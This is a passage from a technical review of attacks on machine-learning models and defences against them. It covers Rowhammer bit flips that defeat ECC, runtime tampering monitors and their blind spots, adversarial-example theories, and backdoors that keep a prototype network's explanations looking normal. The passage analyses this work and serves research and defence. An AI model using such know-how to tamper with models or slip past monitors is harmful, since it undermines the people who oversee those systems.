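A toy version of ECC shows why three flips are worse than two. Number seven stored bits from 1 to 7. Three of them are check bits, in positions 1, 2 and 4. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even, and an eighth bit does the same for the whole set. If one bit flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position:

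| Positions that flip | Checks that fail | Number of 1s in the whole set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Repairs position 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it can't repair |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | "Repairs" position 7, adding a fourth error |

The three flips in the last row look the same as a single flip at position 7. Lin and colleagues saw the same behaviour on the A6000, where ECC changed a fourth bit and reported the triple flip as repaired. The card appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data.

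ECC was designed for accidental faults, such as those caused by radiation, which are rare and usually scattered, so two seldom fall in the same 16-byte block. If n flips land at random among B blocks, about n²/2B pairs of them share a block. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, that is fewer than two pairs per million gigabytes, so ECC stopped GPUHammer almost as reliably as it stops accidents. On the A5000, GPUThor caused 94,389 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, or about 16.8 million blocks. The formula gives an expected 265 pairs, and Lin and colleagues counted 306 double flips.

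Nvidia's advice was therefore sound in 2025 but inadequate a year later, although the error-correcting code had not changed. The number of pairs of flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so a hundred times as many flips produces about ten thousand times as many pairs. Stronger codes can repair several flips in a block, but they need more memory and may slow the card further.

Ordinary ECC remains a good safeguard against accidental faults. Small devices that lack it are at greater risk, especially if they store weights as floating-point numbers.

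### Clipping, extra exits and selective protection

Other defences try to limit the damage after bits flip. Ranger, a system that uses range restriction, records the largest output of each activation layer on a sample of the training images and caps outputs at that value during use. This should contain the huge values that exponent flips produce. It needs no retraining and little extra computation.

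When Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger to six quantized networks and repeated their CoarseHammer attack with the same flips, the attack succeeded exactly as often. Networks that calculate in 8-bit integers already clip large outputs, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were the same as the existing ones. A corrupted bias can push an output to the limit for every image, and clipping leaves it there. Stricter limits for each channel helped one network, ResNet50, where the attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5%. On the other five, the rate stayed above 96%.

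Aegis, a defence published in 2023, adds small classifiers, called exits, at several depths of the network and picks one at random to answer each input. A flip in a late layer affects only the answers from later exits. Aegis increased the number of flips that the gradient-ranked search of Rakin and colleagues needed by up to 38 times. It raised CoarseHammer's median for ResNet18 only from four flips to six, and every attack still reduced the network to guessing. Most of the numbers that CoarseHammer corrupts are in early layers, which feed at least eight of the nine exits. Even when Abumandour and colleagues trained the exits on CoarseHammer's flips, 99% of attacks succeeded, with a median of ten flips.

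Other defences protect only the bits that attackers are most likely to choose, which adds less overhead than checking everything. RADAR guards the top bits of 8-bit weights, because gradient-ranked searches nearly always pick them. HASHTAG hashes the layers that such searches target most often, and NeuroPots adds decoy weights and checks whether anyone has altered them. HammerDodger and ObfusBFA instead keep moving the parameters so that an attacker's list of locations goes out of date.

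Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer avoids all of these defences because it works with almost any bit flip in the biases and other high-precision numbers, which most of the defences leave unprotected. They tested it only against Ranger and Aegis, so their claim about the others is a reasonable but untested prediction. An owner could also protect the high-precision numbers with little overhead, since there are so few of them. That would stop this attack, but a defence based on what current attacks target may fail against one that targets something else.

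### Monitoring the model while it runs

A monitor looks for the effects of a change instead of the change itself. *BARE-AI*, published in October 2026, describes one that would sit on the same chip as the model:

1. Before deployment, record statistics for each layer's outputs, such as their average, their spread and the share that are close to zero.
2. During use, compare the current statistics with the recorded ones. A small classifier decides whether someone has altered the model.
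3. If so, find the layers whose statistics have moved furthest.
4. In those layers, calculate z = (w − μ) / σ for each weight w, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the clean weights. Replace any weight with a very large z, positive or negative, with μ.

The monitor detects large changes much more reliably than small ones. For 32-bit weights, the results were:

| Bit flipped | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
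|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

A missed flip in the fraction bits usually matters little, because the weight hardly changes. False alarms are a more serious problem in safety-critical use. If a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second and the monitor raises a false alarm on 3% of them, the car gets nearly one false alarm every second. The system would need to combine many results before acting, which would give an attack more time to do harm.

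Repair worked well for some image classifiers. After 15 flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, repair restored it to 67.4%. Repair raised the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-3.2-1B only from 22% to 27%, and its accuracy before the attack was 67.3%. The repair cannot recover a weight's original value, and errors build up through the many layers of a language model. The results for sign flips are hard to interpret. In one test, repair raised the accuracy of an attacked ResNet-18 from 29.3% to 46.9%, but another table in the paper gives a recovery figure of 94.1% for what appears to be the same attack.

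*BARE-AI* estimates that the monitor would add less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to chip area, and make each prediction about 10% slower. These estimates are for a very small neural network on the chip, but the detection results come from a larger set of classifiers running as software on a GPU. The paper therefore does not show that the on-chip version detects attacks as well. The monitor's own data would be safe from Rowhammer because it would be stored in a different type of memory inside the chip.

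A backdoor would probably be harder to catch than general damage. Li and colleagues' one-bit backdoor barely affects the network's scores on ordinary images, so the statistics should look normal until someone presents the trigger. If the backdoor was already there when the owner recorded the clean statistics, the monitor would treat the backdoor as part of the healthy model.

### Training against weight changes

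Training can make a network less sensitive to changes in its weights. In 2020, Wu, Xia and Wang proposed shifting the weights in a harmful direction at each training step and training the network to perform well despite the shift. They mainly wanted to improve resistance to altered inputs. The Tsai and Zhang groups later measured resistance to weight changes directly, with the mixed results described earlier.

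Training a model to tolerate changes to its weights needs no extra hardware and adds no computation to each prediction, though it makes training slower. It does not detect attacks. Its main limitation is that it typically prepares the model only for small shifts spread over many weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight is far outside that range.

Some developers instead restrict the values that weights can take. In a binarized network, each weight is a single bit, so a flip can only change its sign. Abumandour and colleagues cite a test in which binarization raised the average number of flips needed to ruin a ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. However, it lowers accuracy and requires complete retraining. The biases stay at high precision because binarizing them would reduce accuracy too much, so CoarseHammer can still attack them.

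### Proving that flips cannot change a prediction

Formal verification aims for a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the last layer of an 8-bit quantized network stores its weights in steps of 0.001 and receives no feature larger than 2. One flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, or 0.128, so it can move one logit by at most 0.256. Three flips can lower the margin by at most 0.768. If an image has a margin of 1, no set of three flips among these weights can change its class, but four flips might, because they can lower the margin by up to 1.024.

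The calculation is harder for earlier layers because it has to follow every possible effect through the rest of the network. Quick methods track a range of values for each unit, but these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the methods may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take far longer. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) combines the two, using the exact method only where the quick one is inconclusive.

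A proof of this kind covers only particular inputs, a stated number of flips and a stated set of bits. The proof in the example covers the last layer's 8-bit weights but not its 32-bit biases, where one flip could move a logit by thousands. It also guarantees only that the prediction will stay the same, so a network could pass the test on an image it already misclassifies.

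## The patterns classifiers use and people do not see

A proof that a prediction can't change does not show which patterns in the image led to it. Attacks on the input raise the same question, because a change that people can't see must still alter something the network responds to. Some researchers look for the answer in the training data, others in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or in how networks represent many features with few neurons.

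### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns of this kind, which they called non-robust features.

In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can push the average of y·f(x) below zero, so that the feature points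 to the wrong class.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two independent measurements, ear shape and a faint texture in the fur. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both are normally distributed, either one alone classifies 84% of the animals correctly. Ordinary training gives texture ten times the weight of ear shape, because texture varies much less.

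Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on harmfully altered inputs, acts here much like extra noise on both measurements. If it adds 1 to each variance, ear shape gets about five times the weight of texture:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy after the worst change of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ear shape only | 84% | 79% |
| Texture only | 84% | 16% |
| Both, ordinary training | 92% | 50% |
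| Both, adversarial training | 85% | 79% |

The ordinary classifier is the most accurate until someone alters the input. A change of 0.2 hardly affects ear shape, but it turns the texture of a typical cat into that of a typical dog.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features, and whether a network can classify with them alone. With the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, they proceeded as follows:

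1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a new class for each training photograph, and alter the photograph slightly so that the classifier assigns it to that class. The change had a length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, that is about 0.009 each on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Label the altered photograph with the new class. People still see a dog, but the label may now be "cat".
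4. Train a second classifier from scratch on these photographs and labels, then test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. The second classifier did far better than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time:

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
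| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the new class was random, the visible content of a photograph did not predict its label. The second classifier must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs. Measurements by the researcher Gabriel Goh showed that only a small amount of its accuracy could come from any visible evidence the alterations added for the new class.

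The last row rules out that explanation, even though its figures are lower. In that experiment, every photograph from one class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn to label all dogs as another animal and get almost every ordinary test photograph wrong. The actual classifier got 43.7% of them right, so it must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though the visible ones also predicted its training labels.

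In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the faint patterns instead. They built new training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a fresh classifier on those images in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs. Under attacks of length 0.25, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. The training data therefore accounts for much of the weakness.

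Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both networks would learn the same features from similar data. In a test of five network designs, the original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from the wrongly labelled images.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and extended the findings. It also discusses whether these features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. This matters in practice because a pattern produced by a particular camera, for example, could predict labels throughout one dataset but fail at another hospital.

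The hypothesis does not explain every adversarial example. In one of the published comments, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new classifier trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

### Weakness without learning

The weakness may instead come from high dimension itself. Researchers have proved that, for certain kinds of data, any decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs. Ilyas and colleagues object that this can't be the whole explanation for photographs, because adversarial training makes networks more robust. Under attacks of length 0.5, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was still right 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary network was never right.

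A network can be vulnerable to small adversarial changes before it has learned anything. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of one score, with all weights drawn at random, as they are before training. For a given input, a single step along the gradient flips the prediction with a probability of at least 95%.

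In a simplified version of the proof, with high probability, the score is within some constant a of zero and the gradient has length at least some constant C. The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so its length remains at least 2C/3. Moving that distance along the gradient, in the direction that brings the score towards zero, therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, enough to reverse its sign.

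The required distance does not grow with the number of input dimensions d, but the length of the input grows roughly as √d if most of its entries are not close to zero. The change therefore shrinks relative to the input as 1/√d. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, 1/√d is about 1/388, although the theorem does not specify the constant in front of it.

"Most" in the paper's title refers to random choices of weights, not to networks in use. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though earlier papers proved similar results for fully connected ReLU networks. The theorem shows that adversarial examples don't require learned patterns, but they may have a different origin in trained networks, because training can move scores away from zero and change the gradients.

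Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of trained networks. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio

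(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is k.

The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to each class had a participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions they effectively span, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. Salvatore and colleagues infer that the images a network accepts as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, so every photograph of a dog lies close to one of them. The same was true of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, even when the text was gibberish.

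They predicted that networks with lower-dimensional classes would be more robust, and found this pattern across 18 networks, though it is only a correlation. The explanation may also be partly circular. Each search began with noise that varied in every direction, so if a short step from any noise image reaches "cat", the results will also vary in almost every direction. But that short step is the weakness the explanation is meant to account for.

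Their simplified mathematical model also gives distances larger than the attacks in their robustness tests could cover. In the model, the typical distance from a random point to a class falls from about 22 to about 7 as the dimension of the class rises to the maximum. The attacks could change each number by at most 8/255, which limits their total length to about 1.7.

### Features that share neurons

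A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the layer's output and the directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works because most features are absent from any one photograph, so those present rarely interfere with each other much. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that attackers could exploit the overlaps.

Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features. If an ordinary photograph activates three of them at a strength of 1, they add at most 0.15 to the cat score, and a small negative bias can cancel that. An attacker who raises all 200 by only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the cat score. The change would look like noise to a person, because the 200 features may have nothing to do with cats.

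Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Each input contained numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence. The network had to compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there were classes, so its representations of the classes overlapped. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could calculate the true class of any altered input and the most efficient attack that the overlaps allowed.

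Standard gradient attacks closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Attacks transferred between separately trained networks only 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features alike. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the features no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

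The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of several networks and compared the overlaps between classes with the attacks' side effects on classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. In a network without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 at the mildest setting of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and rose to 0.79 at stronger settings.

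*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the classifiers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the narrow layer was widened. If interference were the main cause of this weakness, widening the layer should have made the classifiers much harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause the weakness, not that it is necessary.

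Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the primary cause of adversarial examples might be superposition, the sharing of neurons among features. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons, more sharing made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. They could not measure sharing directly in ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a layer's output as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders were more accurate on robust networks, which they took as a sign of less sharing.

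In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a network effectively uses. If sharing causes the weakness, adversarial training should always lower this number. It lowered the number by up to 60% on some ten-class tasks, but on two-class tasks the number as much as doubled. In ResNet-18, it fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Both studies rely on indirect measures, so they don't settle whether robust networks share less.

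The accounts based on data and on superposition may describe the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) planted 30 strong features and 70 weak ones in artificial data. Adversarial training made a small network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so fewer features shared its neurons. But the design made this outcome likely, because the attacker could change each input by a tenth of the average input's length, several times the largest value a weak feature could take.

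### What readable gradients show

The gradient of a class score, displayed as a picture, shows which pixels would raise or lower the score. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues observed that these pictures tend to look more meaningful to people when the network has had adversarial training.

In the cat and dog example, the line between the average cat and the average dog runs almost entirely along ear shape. The ordinary classifier's gradient points mostly along texture, at an angle of 79° to that line. After adversarial training the angle is about 5°, so following the gradient makes a dog look visibly more like a cat. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two normally distributed classes, adversarial training reduces the largest possible angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages.

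A readable gradient is therefore some evidence that a network relies less on faint patterns, though it may not mean that the network uses fewer or simpler features overall, given the increases that Bereska and colleagues found. Adversarial training can also help by moving a network's internal thresholds. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied networks whose internal on-off switches each depend on a weighted sum of the pixels. After adversarial training, typical images lay further from the points where many of the switches flip, and attacks flipped fewer of them.

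A readable gradient does not show that a network sees as people do. Even the most robust of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied accepted far more varied images as members of a class than people would. The images the researchers generated began to resemble the intended class only for the few classes with the lowest dimension. A gradient also describes only how the network responds to small changes around one input, and the network may respond differently elsewhere.

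### What attackers and defenders need to know

An attacker needs only a gradient or enough queries to find one change that works, and can test that change by running the classifier. It doesn't matter to the attacker whether the change reverses a texture or exploits overlapping features.

A defender who wants assurance needs to know which features the model relies on. The defender cannot learn this from test accuracy, because non-robust features also help the model classify ordinary test images correctly.

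Trying many attacks helps, but each failed attack rules out only the changes it tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. Checking every possible change is impossible in practice, because a small photograph has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions if each of its 3,072 numbers can rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A mathematical proof can cover them all without anyone understanding the network, but only for that photograph and that size of change. A hospital could not use such a proof to learn whether the network depends on a pattern that will disappear when the hospital buys a new scanner.

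An accurate explanation of what a model relies on may also be hard to understand. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Some explanation methods favour smooth, recognisable shapes. If a model identified a dog partly by faint texture, a heat map that neatly outlined the dog's ears would leave out the texture, which is the part an attacker could reverse.

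## Whether interpretable models are harder to attack

Critics of opaque models often treat opacity as a security weakness in its own right. If people cannot follow a classifier's computation, they cannot find its flaws by reading it. They also cannot write down what it should do with every possible input, so they have no complete standard to test it against. If someone alters its parameters, a reader can interpret the new values no better than the old ones. On this view, an attacker has more weaknesses to exploit in an opaque model and less risk of discovery.

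In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) call the lack of interpretability the root cause of adversarial vulnerability. They extended a standard image network with a second stage that models what images of each class look like, instead of only the boundaries between classes. Under one strong attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, the combined model was more than 80% accurate, while the standard network alone fell below 20%. But one of their measures of interpretability was how large a change an attack needs. By that measure, any robust model counts as interpretable, so the link they found between interpretability and robustness is partly circular.

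Adversarial training is a counterexample to the "root cause" claim. It makes a network much more robust to altered inputs, but the network still has millions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

### What Rudin's argument covers

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

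Rudin also disputes the belief that opaque models are more accurate. When the data are meaningful measurements, such as age or income, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She suggests that when data are limited, many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough group of them probably includes a simple one.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, this rule list was about as accurate:

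- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Very little of Rudin's case concerns security. She questions whether secrecy stops people from gaming a model in one passage of the main text, which does not discuss adversarial examples or altered parameters. Her point about accidental errors is still relevant. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, a form with 130 answers has about a 73% chance of at least one error. A model with three inputs gives clerks fewer chances to make a mistake and a dishonest person fewer entries to falsify.

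However, a short rule list is easy to damage. Suppose a computer stores the 3 in "more than three prior offences" as the 8-bit integer 00000011. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes the threshold to 67, and the list stops predicting arrest for anyone over 23. Anyone who reads the list will notice a threshold of 67 offences. Flipping the lowest bit changes the threshold to 2, which does less harm but looks reasonable, so a reader would need the original list to know that anything was wrong.

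### A music model that resisted attack

Rule lists work poorly on photographs and sound, so researchers have also built neural networks with a readable stage near the end. A concept-bottleneck model first scores a set of named concepts, then calculates its answer as a weighted sum of those scores.

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) compared an inherently interpretable network with two opaque ones. The networks predicted how musical experts had rated 360 clips of film music for eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. The interpretable network first predicted seven musical features, including dissonance and rhythmic complexity, then used them to predict the ratings. One opaque network predicted the ratings directly. The other also computed seven intermediate numbers, but it was not trained to match them to named features.

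Hoedt and colleagues trained each network ten times and attacked it by following the gradient, changing each input number by at most 0.001. Before the attack, all the networks had average errors of 0.10 or 0.11. The attack increased the errors of both opaque networks much more than those of the interpretable one, which was about as robust as opaque networks with adversarial training. The seven-number stage alone can't explain this, since one of the opaque networks had it too. Using features musicians can hear may make a network rely less on the non-robust features that attacks exploit.

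This is direct evidence that an interpretable model can be harder to attack, but the comparison was not entirely fair because only the interpretable network learned from musicians' ratings of 5,000 clips. This extra data might have made it more robust even if the seven features had meant nothing to people. The study also covers only one task and one method of attack. Its significance test appears to treat ten training runs tested on the same 36 clips as 360 independent results, which would overstate the certainty of the finding.

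### Birds that look like cars

Rudin's example of an interpretable image classifier is a prototype network. During training, it selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new photograph by comparing parts of the photograph with the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities, so the explanation is part of the calculation rather than a later approximation of it.

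The weak point is how the network measures similarity. It compares internal numbers that come from an ordinary opaque network, and two patches with similar numbers may look nothing alike to a person. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, exploited this in networks that identify bird species. They replaced each prototype with the patch from a set of car photographs that the network rated most similar, and then retrained the final layer:

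| Network inside the classifier | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

One altered classifier identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight. This would be a poor way to tamper with a model secretly, because someone who looked through the prototypes would probably notice the cars, although small patches can be hard to recognise. More importantly, car parts worked almost as well as bird parts in two of the three networks. A sensible-looking prototype is therefore weak evidence that the network compares the same things a person would.

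Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in prototype networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small patch in a corner of the image reversed the diagnosis, and an extra term in the training objective kept the displayed explanation close to the one for the unmarked image. The most successful backdoor worked on 91% of skin images and lowered accuracy only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The least successful, on X-rays, worked on about 75% and lowered accuracy by about five points. Inspecting the prototypes would not reveal the patch, because none of the reference images contain it.

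These experiments show that someone can tamper with the opaque part of a prototype network while its readable part still looks normal. They included no ordinary opaque network for comparison, so they don't establish that prototype networks are easier to attack.

### Attacks on named concepts

Baniecki and Biecek expected concept-bottleneck models to be safer because people choose and label the concepts in advance, but they did not test this. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, argues that the named concepts give attackers a new target. For example, someone who wants a malignant mole to pass as benign knows to lower the score for "irregular border".

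Sridhar studied a network that scores 312 visual attributes of a bird and uses the scores to choose among 15 species. The last step is linear, so the smallest change in these scores that would switch the prediction to another species follows the same formula as the distance from a mole to the decision boundary. This change averaged 0.46 for the ordinary network.

This does not show that readable concepts make a model weaker. The same formula applies to the last layer of an opaque network, and Sridhar did not test an opaque network. An attacker also has to change the photograph rather than the concept scores. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the stage that turns pixels into concepts, changing the scores by 0.46 requires changing the pixels by at least 0.46/L, and possibly by much more. Sridhar gives examples of successful attacks on pixels but does not compare how often they succeed on different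 kinds of model.

The paper also proposes a defence that rewards larger distances between concept scores and the decision boundary during training. Its abstract reports an increase in this distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and an accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these figures come from different settings. The model with a distance of about 4,250 was 61.6% accurate, compared with 72.2% for the original. The setting that kept accuracy at 70.2% had a distance of 14.3.

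### Five bit flips in a malware detector

The experiments on music, birds and medical images provide little evidence about how flipped bits affect a model that is simple throughout. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, tested this with detectors for malicious Android apps. Their dataset contains 15,036 apps, 6,412 of them malicious. For each app, it records which of 215 features are present, such as permission to read text messages.

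The simplest detector was a linear support vector machine. It gives each feature one weight, adds up the weights of the features an app has, and classifies the app by the sign of the total. The other simple detector was a pair of hidden Markov models, which describe an app's features as a sequence produced by a few hidden states. One model describes malicious apps and the other benign ones, and the detector chooses the class whose model gives the app the higher probability. Raghapur and Stamp also tested a kernel support vector machine, which compares each app with many training examples, and two small neural networks.

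They stored the parameters as 8-bit integers and searched for the most damaging flips one at a time, as Rakin and colleagues had done for image classifiers:

| Detector | Accuracy before | Effect of the chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.7% | 57.4% after 5 flips |
| Hidden Markov models | 91.4% | 79.4% after 5 flips, about 57% after 24 |
| Kernel | 99.1% | Close to the original accuracy after many flips |
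| Feedforward network, any layer | 94.6% | Slow, steady decline |
| Feedforward network, output layer only | 94.6% | Close to guessing within 13 flips |
| LSTM network | 95.0% | Small losses at first, eventually about 58% |

The linear detector's accuracy fell to 94.2% after one flip, 79.5% after two and 61.8% after three. Its final accuracy of 57.4% equals the share of benign apps in the dataset, which suggests it was classifying almost every app as benign. An antivirus product in that state would let nearly all malware through without raising false alarms.

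A small example shows how so few flips can do this. Suppose a negative total score means "benign", one step of the 8-bit scale is worth 0.01, and a feature found in almost every app has a weight of −0.10. Flipping the bit worth 64 steps changes the weight to −0.74, which lowers the score of every app with that feature by 0.64. Five such flips lower the score of any app with all five features by 3.2. In the linear detector, the search repeatedly selected features related to communication between programs, which many ordinary apps need.

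Raghapur and Stamp conclude that simple models may be more vulnerable to tampering than neural networks. The linear detector's result is striking, but two differences between the experiments could explain much of the gap.

The models also differ in size. The linear detector has 215 weights, so five flips in different weights alter more than 2% of them. The feedforward network has 35,776 weights between its units, so altering the same share would take about 830 flips. Size alone doesn't protect a network, though, since fewer than twenty flips ruined the far larger image classifiers that Rakin and colleagues attacked. The slow decline of two small networks on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about neural networks in general.

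The other is the search. For the simple models, Raghapur and Stamp tried every allowed flip and measured the effect of each, but for the neural networks they tried only flips in the weights with the largest gradients. This may have mattered a lot for the feedforward network. When they confined the attack to the 64 weights in its output layer, 13 flips were enough, but the search over all layers did less damage even though it could in principle have made the same flips. It probably missed them, much as the standard search missed the weakest layer of Hector and colleagues' digit classifier.

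The kernel detector is a fairer comparison because it received the same exhaustive search as the linear one. It held up much better, and its decisions depend on many training examples, so no single parameter has much influence. This supports the idea that spreading a decision over many parameters protects it from a few flips. It doesn't show that readability itself makes a model easier to attack, because the number of parameters doesn't determine how readable a model is.

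A fair test would run the same search for adversarial parameter changes on interpretable and opaque models of similar size and accuracy. None of these studies does that.

### What a reader could notice

The linear detector may be easy to break, but the damage is unusually easy to inspect. Each of its 215 weights belongs to a named feature, and the full list fits on a few printed pages. An analyst could see that the weight for a common function had jumped from −0.10 to −0.74 and ask why. A changed weight in the middle of a neural network would be harder to investigate because it doesn't belong to a named feature.

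Raghapur and Stamp did not test whether analysts would notice a changed weight. An analyst with the original list of weights could easily spot the change, but a cryptographic hash would detect it more reliably. Readability is most useful when no trusted copy exists, and the analyst then has to judge whether −0.74 is a reasonable weight. That can be difficult because features often occur together, and training may give one of them a strange weight to balance another.

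The features that matter most are also a poor guide to which bits are dangerous. Raghapur and Stamp scaled each probability in the hidden Markov models up and down by 5% to 75% and listed the features that affected the model's scores most. Only two of these features were among those the bit search had chosen.

Small models have less room for hidden content. In the 32-bit version of the linear detector, changing the lowest 20 bits of every weight had little effect on accuracy, so someone could hide about 4,300 bits of data there, or roughly half a kilobyte. The LSTM network tolerated similar changes but has about 71,000 weights, enough to hide around 180 kilobytes. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable also need large numbers of random parameters, which a short rule list does not have.

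Even a readable model can mislead the person reading it. *No silver bullet* argues that people can't rely on manual inspection to find explanations that are both correct and free of unnecessary conditions. In the rule list for arrests, for example, a 30-year-old with five prior offences matches the third rule. Someone who follows the list from the top might explain the prediction by age and prior offences, because the earlier rules test age. But the list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, whatever their age. *No silver bullet* proposes computing the explanation instead, which software can do very quickly for decision trees and rule lists.

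Interpretable models have a similar advantage when people try to specify correct behaviour. Nobody can define malware completely in terms of 215 features, so interpretable and opaque detectors both lack a full specification. But people can state partial requirements, such as that more unpaid debt must never improve a credit score. In a linear model, they can check this by reading the sign of a weight, whereas a deep network may require a difficult proof.

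### Secrecy as a defence

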